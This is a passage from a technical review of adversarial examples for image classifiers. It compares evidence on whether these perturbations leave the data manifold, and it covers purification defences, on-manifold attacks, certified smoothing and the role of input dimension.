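These small shares are about what simple geometry would give. Suppose the score changes linearly near the image, with gradient g. If the attacker moves along g, the tangent part contributes a share ‖d_T‖²/‖d‖², or 1/R², of the total effect. An attacker confined to the tangent space faces a slope of ‖g‖/R and so must move R times as far as an unconfined one to cross the boundary, while one confined to the normal space must move 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times as far.

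Shamir and colleagues ran both kinds of confined attack as well, by projecting every PGD step onto the tangent or the normal space. The linear formulas predict all of their results well:

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent share of the effect, measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Linear prediction | 7.4% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Distance for tangent-only attack, relative to unrestricted, measured | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
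| Linear prediction | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Distance for normal-only attack, relative to unrestricted, measured | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Linear prediction | 1.04 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

The formulas apply to any subspace, not just one tangent to a manifold. An attack confined to a random subspace with the same number of dimensions would need about 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 times the unrestricted distance. On MNIST and ImageNet, an attack confined to the approximate manifold therefore needs a shorter distance than one confined to a random subspace, but on CIFAR-10 it needs a longer one.

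The same numbers also show how steeply the score changes along a typical single direction. On MNIST, the root-mean-square slope along a tangent direction is about twice the slope along a normal one. The ratio is about 1.2 on ImageNet and 0.9 on CIFAR-10. The gradient points mostly off the manifold because there are 23 to 48 times as many normal directions as tangent ones, and their small slopes add up.

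The measurements support, in a limited sense, the claim that leaving the manifold causes the error, because the part of the perturbation normal to the manifold produces nearly all of the effect, and removing it would usually remove the error. But they don't show that networks are unusually steep off the manifold. The dimpled manifold model needs that steepness for its account of training to explain anything that counting dimensions doesn't.

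### Error in the autoencoder

All these figures depend on the autoencoder, and it reproduces photographs poorly. Its reconstructions of CIFAR-10 test images are 7.88 away from the originals on average, while the unrestricted attack needs a perturbation of only about 0.3. The natural image is thus already 26 times farther from the approximate manifold than the adversarial example is from the natural image. A shift of 0.3 perpendicular to the error would raise the distance from 7.88 to

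√(7.88² + 0.3²) ≈ 7.886.

On ImageNet, the reconstruction error is 38.76 and the perturbation is about 0.15, so the distance would increase by around 0.0003. The increase would be much larger on MNIST, where the error is 2.1 and a perturbation of about 1.0 would raise the distance to 2.3.

The paper's two figures for this error also cannot both be right on the same scale. Its mean squared error for CIFAR-10 is 0.0001, which would imply a typical distance of only about 0.55 if it is an average over pixels. Even from that smaller distance, the perturbation would raise the distance only to about 0.63.

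The error affects the measured direction of the perturbation as well as the distance. Shamir and colleagues computed the tangent space at the reconstruction rather than at the photograph, and the two may be oriented differently. Natural images also vary in fine detail that the autoencoder loses, and the method counts those directions as normal to the manifold. A perturbation that changed this detail would therefore appear to leave the manifold. The non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues might be detail of this kind. An autoencoder can also include directions in which no natural image varies. Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may be a subset or a superset of the true ones.

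### Gradients of standard and robust networks

Bordt and colleagues avoided the reconstruction error by generating their own dataset. They trained an autoencoder on MNIST, decoded random codes into new digits, and trained a classifier on those digits. These images lie exactly on a 10-dimensional manifold in a space of 1,024 dimensions, and the decoder gives the tangent space at each one.

They measured the length of the tangent part of the gradient as a fraction of the gradient's total length, which is the inverse of R. For a random vector, this fraction would be about √(10/1,024), or 0.1. For an ordinary network it averaged 0.31, which corresponds to roughly ten times the random share of squared length, but about 90% of the squared length was still normal to the manifold. Here too, the score was about 3.3 times as steep per direction along the manifold as normal to it.

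Bordt and colleagues found that the gradient had a larger tangent part than chance would give on all six of their datasets. On CIFAR-10, the tangent fraction averaged 0.27 for the images they used in a study with human viewers, compared with about 0.22 by chance. The perturbations that Shamir and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 had a smaller tangent part than chance would give. The two results need not conflict, because Bordt and colleagues replaced each CIFAR-10 photograph with its autoencoder reconstruction before training the classifier, which removed fine detail that the autoencoder could not represent.

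Before training, the gradient was no more aligned with the tangent space than a random vector. It turned rapidly towards the tangent space in the first steps of training, then partly away again as the network fitted the labels more closely. Tanay and Griffin's account of overfitting would predict the later decline in alignment. The early rise fits a simpler idea, that a network first learns the differences between classes that run along the manifold, while its slopes normal to the manifold start out random.

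Adversarial training prevented the later decline. It raised the tangent fraction from 0.31 to 0.68 on the generated digits, and also raised it on the other datasets Bordt and colleagues tested. At 0.68, 46% of the gradient's squared length is tangent to the manifold, and the angle between the gradient and the manifold is about 47 degrees. By the linear formulas, an attack confined to the manifold would have to move about 1.5 times as far as an unrestricted one, compared with 3.2 times for the ordinary network. If adversarial training left the tangent slope unchanged, it reduced the normal slope by a factor of about 2.8.

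So adversarial examples leave the manifold almost perpendicularly for ordinary networks, but not for this robust one. Deeper dimples would produce this change. A network that stopped using fragile patterns would also produce it if most of those patterns lie in directions that the autoencoder treats as normal, so we can't tell from the change alone which explanation is right.

### Probability instead of distance

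A density model avoids the need for a tangent space. Song and colleagues trained one, PixelCNN, on clean CIFAR-10 images. It predicts the probability of each pixel value from the preceding ones and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole image. They then compared clean images with images altered by random noise and by several attacks, none of which changed any coordinate by more than 8/255. The attacked images typically had probabilities several orders of magnitude lower than those of training and test images.

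The drop in probability did not match the loss of accuracy, however. Random noise produced some of the most noticeable drops in probability, but a ResNet still classified 87% of the noisy images correctly. PGD also produced noticeable drops, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which are designed to find smaller perturbations, were harder to detect from the probabilities but reduced accuracy to 6% and 0%, respectively. The probability therefore depended mainly on the size of the change. These results support the claim that adversarial examples lie off the manifold, if that means they lie in regions of low density, but they provide no evidence that adversarial perturbations go farther off it than random ones of the same size.

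### Putting images back

If leaving the manifold causes the error, returning the image to the manifold should correct the error. Song and colleagues tried this with PixelDefend, which goes through an image pixel by pixel and replaces each value with the most probable value within 16/255 of the original. The classifier then labels the result. This kind of defence is called purification.

On CIFAR-10, purification raised a standard ResNet's accuracy from 0% to 46% under PGD with a limit of 8/255, and lowered its accuracy on clean images from 92% to 85%. Against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, it restored accuracy to about 80%, and the probabilities of the purified images were barely distinguishable from those of clean images.

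They compared this with feature squeezing, which reduces the number of colours and smooths the image with a filter, without using a model of natural images. Feature squeezing also restored accuracy to between 75% and 78% against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner, so crude smoothing is evidently enough to destroy those perturbations. Against PGD, feature squeezing achieved 0%, so the 46% is better evidence that a return towards natural images matters.

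None of these attacks took the purifier into account. Song and colleagues also attacked the purifier and classifier together, but the gradients vanished over the long computation and the attack left the images unchanged. The defense may still make errors that this attack could not find. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner got round the problem by computing the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which change clean images little, but much less well against diffusion-based purifiers, which change them a lot.

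A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To purify an image, one adds random noise and then uses the model to remove it step by step, in the hope that the adversarial perturbation disappears too. The best-known version, DiffPure, was first reported to have 70.64% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the usual attacks were strong enough to test it. An attack with full gradients, averaged over many random draws, lowered accuracy to 46.84%, and *ADBM* (2024) measured 45.83% with a similar attack. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the exact random noise that the purifier would use, and accuracy fell to 16.8%.

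A real attacker would not know that noise, so 46% is the fairer estimate of practical protection. The test with known noise is more informative about geometry, because it separates the removal of perturbations from the difficulty of attacking a purifier whose noise changes. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, made the same comparison with their own version of the purifier. Accuracy under PGD was 71.9% when the noise varied and 23.7% when they fixed it. Perturbations they made for two different noise settings had a correlation of only 0.08, so an attack made for one setting is poorly suited to another.

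They also measured how far the purified images were from the originals. PGD had moved CIFAR-10 images 1.08 away on average, and after purification they were 3.64 away. Purification also increased the distance when random noise replaced the attack, and with two other ways of running the diffusion model. Purification therefore does not undo the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* reaches a similar conclusion from maps of how purifiers respond to small changes. Purifiers usually smooth or redirect a perturbation and rarely restore the original response.

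The genuine part of the protection comes from compression. Yuezhang and Wei found that, with the noise fixed, the purifier shrank a cloud of slightly altered copies of an image from an average radius of 1.00 to 0.24, around a new centre. Across different settings, stronger compression went with higher accuracy. Accuracy under attack was 0.1% when the purifier shrank random perturbations to 55% of their length, and 43% when it shrank them to 18%. In their analysis, they attribute the compression to directions off the manifold and find that movements along the manifold largely survive.

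This moderately supports the cause claim, because shrinking mainly off-manifold displacements prevents some errors. The remaining errors are hard to interpret, because the surviving perturbation might run along the manifold or might be an off-manifold displacement that the purifier failed to remove. A perturbation of length 1.08 that shrinks to 23% is still about 0.25 long, close to the average of 0.3 that fooled the CIFAR-10 network of Shamir and colleagues. An attacker who knows the purifier can also choose the directions that shrink least.

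Diffusion purification is still a much weaker defence than the best adversarial training. Even the 43% setting falls well short of the 71% that one of the most robust networks reaches on CIFAR-10 at the same attack size.

### Noise of equal size

Normal directions greatly outnumber tangent ones, so an attack that can use all of them has an advantage even if no single direction is especially sensitive. Random noise of fixed total size removes this advantage, because spreading the same noise over more directions leaves less in each. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*.

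They treated an image as a matrix of pixel values. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight called a singular value, and a few patterns account for most of a typical image. One kind of noise changed only the weights, so the altered image used the same patterns as the original. Other kinds changed every pixel independently, or added the same random offsets to all rows or all columns. They gave every kind of noise the same total size before clipping pixels to the valid range.

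Noise that kept the original patterns reduced accuracy and confidence much more slowly than the other kinds, both in a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and in small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. In one example, it made a handwritten 5 look more like an 8 to a person, but the network still classified it as a 5 with high confidence. Barely visible pixel noise caused an error in the same network.

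Soleymani and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values at each layer of a network. They prove that in deep networks with this step, two nearby inputs can move apart exponentially with depth if one is built from fewer patterns than the other. This is a worst case, and generic pairs of nearby inputs in their experiments did not separate this way. In matched networks without batch normalisation, accuracy typically fell more gradually as the noise grew.

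The result resembles the off-manifold hypothesis, but the experiment used the subspace of a single image. Moving an object sideways stays on the data manifold but changes the patterns in the matrix, while random changes to the patterns' weights can produce an image unlike any natural one. Row and column offsets also complicate the explanation, because they did more harm than noise confined to the original patterns, even though they often leave the number of important patterns unchanged or reduce it. All of the noise was random, whereas an attacker searches for the most harmful direction.

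### A measurement that would decide

Soleymani and colleagues' design would be more decisive if it used the tangent space of a known data manifold instead of one image's patterns. Bordt and colleagues' generated digits already provide such a manifold. Researchers could train classifiers on generated images, find the shortest adversarial perturbation for each new image, and split it into the parts tangent and normal to the manifold.

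A test of the location claim would compare the tangent share of adversarial perturbations with that of random ones, including some with the same mix of coarse and fine detail. This control matters because autoencoders preserve coarse detail best, so a perturbation could appear to have an unusually large normal component merely because it is fine-grained. A test of the cause claim would remove the tangent and normal components in turn, then repeat the removal with random subspaces of the same dimensions. Adding tangent and normal noise of equal size would show which directions the model is more sensitive to on average.

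If individual normal directions were steeper than individual tangent directions, training or initialisation would have to explain the difference, as the off-manifold hypothesis proposes. If they were equally steep or less steep, the greater number of normal directions would be enough to explain why perturbations point off the manifold. The gradients on the generated digits support the second explanation, but nobody has yet reported the removal tests on those digits.

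Measuring this is harder for photographs. To be useful, an approximate manifold for CIFAR-10 would have to pass much closer to test images than 0.3, the length of the perturbations, but the current distance is 7.88. Better generative models come closer to real images, but Bordt and colleagues note that the best models of the type they used need almost as many code dimensions as the image has coordinates. The tangent space then fills nearly the whole image space, so even a random perturbation lies almost entirely within it.

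## Do adversarial examples exist on the manifold of real images?

Even if ordinary attacks mostly push images off the manifold, a search that stays on it might also find errors. Gilmer and colleagues found such errors on artificial spheres, where a point's distance from the centre gives its true label. Natural images have no such formula, so researchers searching among them need another way to tell whether an altered image has kept its label.

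### Keeping the true label

Stutz and colleagues define the true label by probability. Let p(y | x) be the probability, in the true distribution of natural data, that an image x has label y. Suppose someone alters an image with label y and the result x̃ lies on the manifold. Then x̃ is an on-manifold adversarial example if f(x̃) ≠ y although

p(y | x̃) > p(y′ | x̃) for every other label y′.

Ordinary attacks limit how much the pixels can change in order to keep the true label the same. This limit works poorly along the manifold, because rotating a letter slightly changes many pixels but leaves it the same letter, while adding one short stroke turns an F into an E. Stutz and colleagues show that even an arbitrarily small change can alter the true label, using the example of two classes on a line, one always at 0 and the other always at ε. Moving a point from 0 to ε changes a perfect classifier's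 answer, but the new answer is correct.

Nobody knows the distribution p of real images or can list the images on the manifold, so researchers use a generative model to approximate both. The model's decoder turns a short list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image. If the model is good, searching over codes amounts to searching over images that look natural. Stutz and colleagues trained a separate model for each class, so that the model for the digit 8 should produce only 8s.

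### Searching through latent codes

Their models were VAE-GANs, which combine an autoencoder with a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Training against this second network pushes the decoder to produce realistic detail. Each code had ten numbers, which roughly followed a standard normal distribution.

The attack first encodes a test image x as a code z. It adds a small random change ζ, decodes z + ζ into an image and gives that image to the classifier. The gradient of the classifier's loss then passes back through the decoder, which shows how to change ζ to raise the loss. After each step, the attack returns every coordinate of ζ to the allowed range. In symbols, it looks for

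max over ζ of L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ 0.3.

The attack takes up to 40 steps from each of five random starts and stops as soon as the predicted label changes. With learned models, the code must also stay between −2 and 2 in every coordinate. Stutz and colleagues ran this attack on 2,500 test images. They ran regular PGD, with an L∞ limit of 0.3, on 1,000 test images.

One limit of 0.3 applies to codes and the other to pixels, so the two are not comparable. A code can move by up to 0.3√10, or about 0.95, and two random codes are typically about 4.5 apart. So the search can cover about a fifth of the typical distance between the codes of two unrelated images of the same class.

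The exact manifold was known for FONTS, the artificial letters, so the search needed no learned model there. The other datasets were EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs that the classifiers had to label male or female. The search found errors on all four datasets, though on-manifold adversarial examples were significantly harder to obtain than regular ones. The attack shifted, sheared, scaled or rotated letters in FONTS, removed the tail of an 8 in EMNIST, and removed the collar of a pullover in Fashion-MNIST. Most of the CelebA examples did not look very realistic.

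### Test error and the two kinds of attack

Stutz and colleagues trained five classifiers at each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The success rate of regular attacks barely changed, except against adversarially trained networks. Against fully connected networks, it stayed near 100% regardless of test error.

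They explain that an on-manifold adversarial example is an image the data distribution could have produced, so misclassifying it is an ordinary generalisation error, which more data makes less common. More training images do not help with regular adversarial examples, because these mostly lie where no training image would fall. The off-manifold hypothesis predicts this difference, which is some of the best evidence not based on measuring angles that adversarial examples fool models because they lie off the manifold. The link between on-manifold errors and generalisation was clear on FONTS and EMNIST but weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the generated errors were less like real ones.

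Training on on-manifold adversarial examples should improve ordinary accuracy, and it did where the manifold was known or easy to learn. The gain was large on FONTS, especially with few training images, smaller on EMNIST, and almost absent on Fashion-MNIST. Training instead on adversarial examples found by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the training images, which requires no generative model, restored the gain on both EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Regular adversarial training on FONTS, by contrast, needed roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the accuracy of normal training.

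Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is "essentially generalization". This claims more than their experiment shows, because test error is an average and an attack searches for the worst case. The sphere network made no errors on 20 million random points, but a search confined to the spheres found errors near typical points. Each letter in FONTS varies in only six ways, so a large training set can cover those variations far more densely than 50 million points cover a sphere in 500 dimensions. On-manifold robustness could be less closely tied to test error on a manifold with more dimensions.

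### Attacks that seem stronger on the manifold

*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reports a different result for photographs, with attacks near the manifold succeeding more often than attacks off it. One of the paper's attacks runs PGD on the latent codes of a generative model that takes the class as an extra input. The table compares the classifiers' accuracy under this attack and under ordinary PGD on pixels.

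| Dataset | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | Adversarial, on pixels | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, on pixels | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | Adversarial, on pixels | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |

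For ordinary networks, the latent attack was stronger than the pixel attack only on CIFAR-10, by two percentage points. It was far stronger against adversarially trained networks on all three datasets, but those networks had been trained against the pixel attack and not the latent one. Networks trained on latent attacks had the opposite weakness. On MNIST, their accuracy was 96.8% under latent attack and 2.1% under pixel attack.

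The sizes of the two attacks were also not measured on a common scale. On CIFAR-10, pixels could change by up to 8/255 and codes by up to 0.1. Xiao and colleagues chose the limits on codes by looking at the quality of the resulting images, and they note that these images can be far from the originals.

Their second attack avoids this problem by measuring both kinds of perturbation in pixels. They found the directions in which images of one class vary most and least, then confined an L2 attack of size 0.5 to either the 500 directions of greatest variation or the 500 of least. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network's accuracy fell to 12% with the directions of greatest variation and 22% with those of least, compared with about 5% under an unrestricted attack. For an adversarially trained network, they report accuracies of 58.74% and 66.43% with 1,000 directions. They take the directions of greatest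 variation to be more harmful, but they are inconsistent about which figure belongs to which set of directions.

This comparison is fairer, but its 500 directions are a poor approximation of the manifold. If a class of small photographs has about 20 intrinsic dimensions, as Salvatore and colleagues estimate, at least 480 of those directions are normal to the manifold at any image. A straight step among them can easily produce something that no camera would record. The test does show that vulnerability in CIFAR-10 networks is not confined to directions in which the data hardly vary.

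### Reconciling this with the constrained attacks

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* appears to report the opposite, since its attacks confined to an approximate manifold needed perturbations about four to six times as large as unrestricted ones did. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared different things.

Shamir and colleagues compared a small set of directions with all the rest (128 against 2,944 on CIFAR-10), and the larger set gives an attacker more slopes to combine. Xiao and colleagues compared two sets of 500 directions. The two results are compatible if individual directions near the manifold are about as steep as those off it, or slightly steeper, but far fewer.

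The two studies also measured different things. Shamir and colleagues recorded the distance an attack needed, which on CIFAR-10 averaged 0.30 without restriction and 1.87 within the approximate tangent space. Xiao and colleagues fixed a size limit and counted successes. Their pixel limit of 8/255 allows an L2 distance of up to 1.74, nearly six times the unrestricted average that Shamir and colleagues found. Even an inefficient attack can succeed on nearly every image with a limit that large, so a difference between 5.4% and 3.4% accuracy is weak evidence of which errors are closer.

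The approximations of the manifold also differed. Shamir and colleagues used the flat tangent space of an autoencoder trained on only two classes of photographs, while a search through latent codes can follow a curved surface and change an image much more. One study used a seven-layer convolutional network and the other an 18-layer ResNet.

A mathematical model in Xiao and colleagues helps to explain why adversarial training on pixels leaves a network open to latent attacks. It represents a class by a normal distribution, and adversarial training changes the variance that the model learns in each direction. Let λ be the true variance in one direction and L a penalty on the perturbation's size, so that a larger L means a weaker attack. The learned variance is then λ multiplied by

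1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/(Lλ) + 1/4).

This factor is 1.02 where Lλ is 100 and 2.62 where Lλ is 1. The model therefore learns to tolerate changes in directions where the data vary little, and it changes little in other directions. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in adversarial examples made against trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the same model, if the data do not vary in some direction, an unrestricted attack causes an infinite loss, while an attack restricted to the data's own directions causes a finite one. Their theory is therefore consistent with Shamir and colleagues' view that leaving the manifold is the easiest way to fool a network.

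### Images whose labels a program can check

Kindermans and Staats built Squiggles, a dataset of 60 × 60 images that each show a single curve. The task is to say whether the curve crosses itself. In the version they attacked, a latent code of 1,200 numbers determines 100 points along the curve. Those points determine both the image and, by a geometric calculation, its true label. An attacker can therefore change the code to produce a new image that is exactly on the manifold, then recompute the true label.

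They trained a 34-layer ResNet on 66 million images, using each image only once, and it classified 98.75% of new images correctly. They then ran PGD on the codes with nine L2 limits, doubling from 0.01875 to 4.8.

Accuracy fell only to 94.8% at the most harmful limit, 0.075. A pixel attack with an L2 norm of 0.15, which is very hard to see, lowered it to 12.86%.

Larger changes to the code reduced accuracy less, because they often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. But worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the limit on the size of the change, since any error within 0.075 of a code is also within 0.15 of it. The larger searches must have missed errors that the smaller ones found, probably because nothing kept them on the original side of the true boundary. So 94.8% is an upper bound on the network's on-manifold robustness, and a search restricted to codes that keep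 the original true label might find more errors.

The remaining errors were mostly hard cases. About 6% of ordinary images lay within 0.01875 of the true class boundary, measured in codes, compared with 53% of the images that the network misclassified without any attack. The share for on-manifold adversarial errors was between these two figures, and many of those images look ambiguous to people. The errors from pixel attacks were no closer to the true boundary than ordinary images.

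Kindermans and Staats also thickened the manifold by adding random noise vectors, typically of length 4.8, to the training images. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%. They attribute the improvement to the attacked images now lying within the training distribution. Training with noise also smooths a classifier in every direction, so the result supports the claim that leaving the manifold causes the errors but doesn't rule out smoothing as the reason for the improvement.

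These results come from an unusually well-trained network, trained on 66 million images. When it was trained on about 33,000 images, its accuracy without an attack was only 89.35%. If on-manifold errors increase with test error, as they did for Stutz and colleagues, the network trained on fewer images would make many more of them. Most image datasets are closer in size to 33,000 images than to 66 million.

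*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (Mahler, Berry and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for rendered images of seven vehicle types with known camera angles. The attack estimates the manifold from the data without a neural generator, steps along the part of the gradient tangent to it, and then projects the image back onto it. Starting from a pickup truck seen from 30 degrees above, the attack produced an image that the classifier got wrong at about 39 degrees. The classifier had trained only on views from 10 to 30 degrees, and it also misclassified ordinary images from around that angle. In a second case, the classifier labeled an SUV a "box truck" when a reflection appeared on its side, a rare feature that also caused errors in the training data.

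The tangent part of the gradient was several orders of magnitude smaller than the whole. If the gradient pointed in a random direction, its tangent part would be about 157 times smaller than the whole, since only two of the 49,152 dimensions are tangent.

### Errors made with diffusion models

Newer generators can produce detailed photographs, which makes the search possible on ImageNet. *NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) defines a natural adversarial example as any unperturbed natural image that a classifier gets wrong. Such errors often occur because the classifier relies on context. For example, a classifier that associates sharks with the sea may fail on a shark lying on sand.

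Their method uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate an image of the true class from noise. It steers generation towards images that fit a prompt naming both the true class and a wrong one, and follows the classifier's gradient towards the wrong class. It averages the classifier's output over several transformed copies of the image, which weakens ordinary adversarial noise.

Of the images made against a ResNet-50 with a target class similar to the true one, 99.3% fooled that network. They fooled eight other networks 64% of the time on average, compared with 7% for PGD perturbations and an error rate of 6% on clean images. Two of the eight had adversarial training, and the images fooled each of them about two-thirds of the time. Errors that so many networks share are more likely to come from patterns in the data than from something peculiar to one network's weights.

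But using a generator does not guarantee that the result is on the manifold. When the diffusion model follows the classifier's gradient without the other steps, the result differs from the unguided image by little more than an ordinary adversarial perturbation. Collins and colleagues suggest that generation then ends up in the adversarial regions right beside the manifold. Realism also varied within their method. Images aimed at random wrong classes were statistically closer to known natural errors but lower in quality. For one large network, visible artefacts inflated the success rate.

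### Guarantees along the manifold

A certificate can rule out errors that an attack might miss. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability at least p under normal noise of standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than σΦ⁻¹(p) can change it.

In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) find the 500 training images nearest to the input, measure how much these vary in each direction, and add noise in proportion. The certified region is then an ellipsoid that extends farthest in the directions where these images vary most.

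Niazi and colleagues tested a classifier that detects smiles in CelebA photographs. At σ = 0.02, it was correct and certified on 93% of images with ordinary noise and 92% with shaped noise. At σ = 1, the figures were 45% and 86%, and with ordinary noise the classifier had collapsed to predicting "no smile". They point out that the same σ means very different amounts of noise in the two methods, but their comparisons at equal size suggest that confining noise to the data's own directions is still an important part of the gain.

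The guarantee covers only a small region. With 100 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence, p can be at most about 0.933 even if every copy gets the same answer, so the radius is at most 1.5σ. Each of the 500 neighbours is about 22σ from their common average. The guarantee is also limited to the smoothed classifier and to a flat approximation of the manifold, which suits aligned faces better than photographs in general.

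It also doesn't check the true label. The shaped noise visibly alters smiles and opens or closes mouths, so a smile detector that gives the same output throughout the region might be wrong in part of it.

### Are these errors on the manifold, and are they new?

The first doubt about on-manifold examples is that imperfect generators produce images off the true manifold. This is a serious problem for CelebA and ImageNet, and Stutz and colleagues acknowledge it even for some letters from their learned models. It cannot explain the errors on FONTS or Squiggles, because the generating process defines the manifold in those datasets. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore exist for image classifiers, at least on artificial images, but we don't yet know how common they are among photographs.

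It is harder to ensure that a generated image keeps its true label. A separate generator for each class approximates p(x | y), the distribution of images in that class, but the definition depends on p(y | x), the probability of a class given the image. A generator of 7s can therefore produce a figure that is more probably a 1. Kindermans and Staats criticise both Stutz and colleagues and the sphere experiments for assuming that classes lie on separate manifolds, when some handwritten 7s and 1s are indistinguishable. When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, their search crossed class boundaries even after they reduced the limit on codes to 0.1, and training on the results slightly reduced accuracy. *NatADiff* takes the true label from the prompt but deliberately mixes in another class, so any image whose class really changed would count as a success.

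One can also object that a removed collar or a new camera angle just makes a hard test image, and that calling the resulting error adversarial adds nothing. Stutz and colleagues largely accept this, and Collins and colleagues build it into their definition. But an attack can still show how close the nearest such error is to a typical image, which test error does not measure. On the spheres, nearly every point had an error close to it, even though the error rate was too small to measure. On Squiggles, with ample data, the attack succeeded on few images, and those tended to be near the true boundary.

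Researchers could use Squiggles to settle much of this for artificial images. For each new image, they could search the manifold for the nearest error, stopping at the true class boundary, and record the distance in pixels. They could compare that with the distance needed to cause an error in random subspaces of the same dimension, and repeat the test on networks trained with 33,000 to 66 million images. If the errors moved to the class boundary as test error fell, on-manifold vulnerability would be ordinary generalisation error. If they stayed close to typical images, it would be a separate weakness that more data does not remove.

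Testing this on photographs would require a far more accurate generator. Several people who did not know the intended class would also have to label the altered images, because no program can compute the true label.

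## Which dimension makes a classifier vulnerable?

Both sides of the dispute attribute vulnerability to high dimension, but they mean different quantities. The bound for concentric spheres depends on the dimension of the surface that the data fill, while the bound on the slopes that leftover weights cause depends on the fraction of directions that lead off the data. Ambient dimension is the sum of intrinsic dimension (the dimension of that surface) and codimension (the number of directions off it). An experiment therefore cannot change one of the three alone, which makes it easy to attribute the vulnerability to the wrong one.

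### Ambient dimension

If the number of pixels were itself the cause, networks would become more fragile as images grew, whatever the images showed. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argue that standard networks start out this way. For a small perturbation, the rise in the loss L is close to the dot product of the gradient and the perturbation. An attacker who must keep the perturbation's Lp norm below ε_p can therefore raise the loss by about

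ε_p · ‖∇ₓL‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Under an L∞ limit, q is 1, so the rise is the limit times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's coordinates. Among CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways, the average size of the gradient almost completely determined how often attacks succeeded.

Comparing images of different sizes requires a rule for how the limit on perturbation size changes with the number of coordinates d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues hold the change per pixel, ε_∞, constant. The limit in the Lp norm is then ε_p = ε_∞ · d^(1/p), so an L2 limit grows with √d.

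When a single unit receives d pixels, standard initialisation gives each weight a variance of about 1/d, which keeps the unit's output from growing with the number of inputs. A typical weight then has size 1/√d. The absolute values of the d weights add up to about √d, so the attacker can move the output by about ε_∞√d. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to d because they held the average weight fixed. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove the √d rule, at initialisation, for fully connected and convolutional networks of any depth. Their theorems do not cover residual networks.

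Tanay and Griffin objected to the linearity argument on the grounds that the correct score also grows with d. With random weights, the correct score doesn't grow this way, because terms of random sign largely cancel, while the attacker makes every term add up. If the weights match a large pattern in the image, the correct score does grow, and extra pixels give the attacker no advantage. The linearity argument therefore depends on how closely training aligns the weights with the data.

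Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters on each size. Accuracy on clean images did not change, but the networks became more vulnerable as the images got larger. The sum of the gradient's absolute values still grew with √d after training. Adversarial training weakened this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but accuracy began to fall at about that point.

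This does not show that ambient dimension is the cause, because copying pixels adds only codimension. At 256 pixels per side, each original pixel becomes an 8 × 8 block, so the images can vary in 1/64 of the available directions. If the gradient points in a random direction, 63/64 of its squared length lies in the other directions. An attacker who had to change each block uniformly would gain nothing from the enlargement, since the allowed L2 length is eight times greater but the gradient's component along such changes is eight times smaller. The extra vulnerability therefore comes entirely from directions in which the images never vary.

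The predicted growth in vulnerability with d also depends on how the attacker's changes are limited. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that the L2 length of the gradient of a network's scores does not depend on d at initialisation, so the predicted growth disappears under a fixed L2 limit. It remains when the attacker may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount, which is a reasonable model of what people fail to notice.

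Photographs that are actually sharper are a different case because their extra pixels carry information. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, vulnerability again rose with resolution, but adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full 256-pixel images than on reduced copies. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* reports a similar trend for ordinary and robust networks of several designs. Forcing a specific wrong label takes only a slightly larger perturbation than causing any error, and the difference shrinks as resolution rises.

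During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images, and the gap increased with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that away from the training points, gradients tend to return to their values at initialisation. This suggestion links the gradient argument to leftover weights.

### Intrinsic dimension

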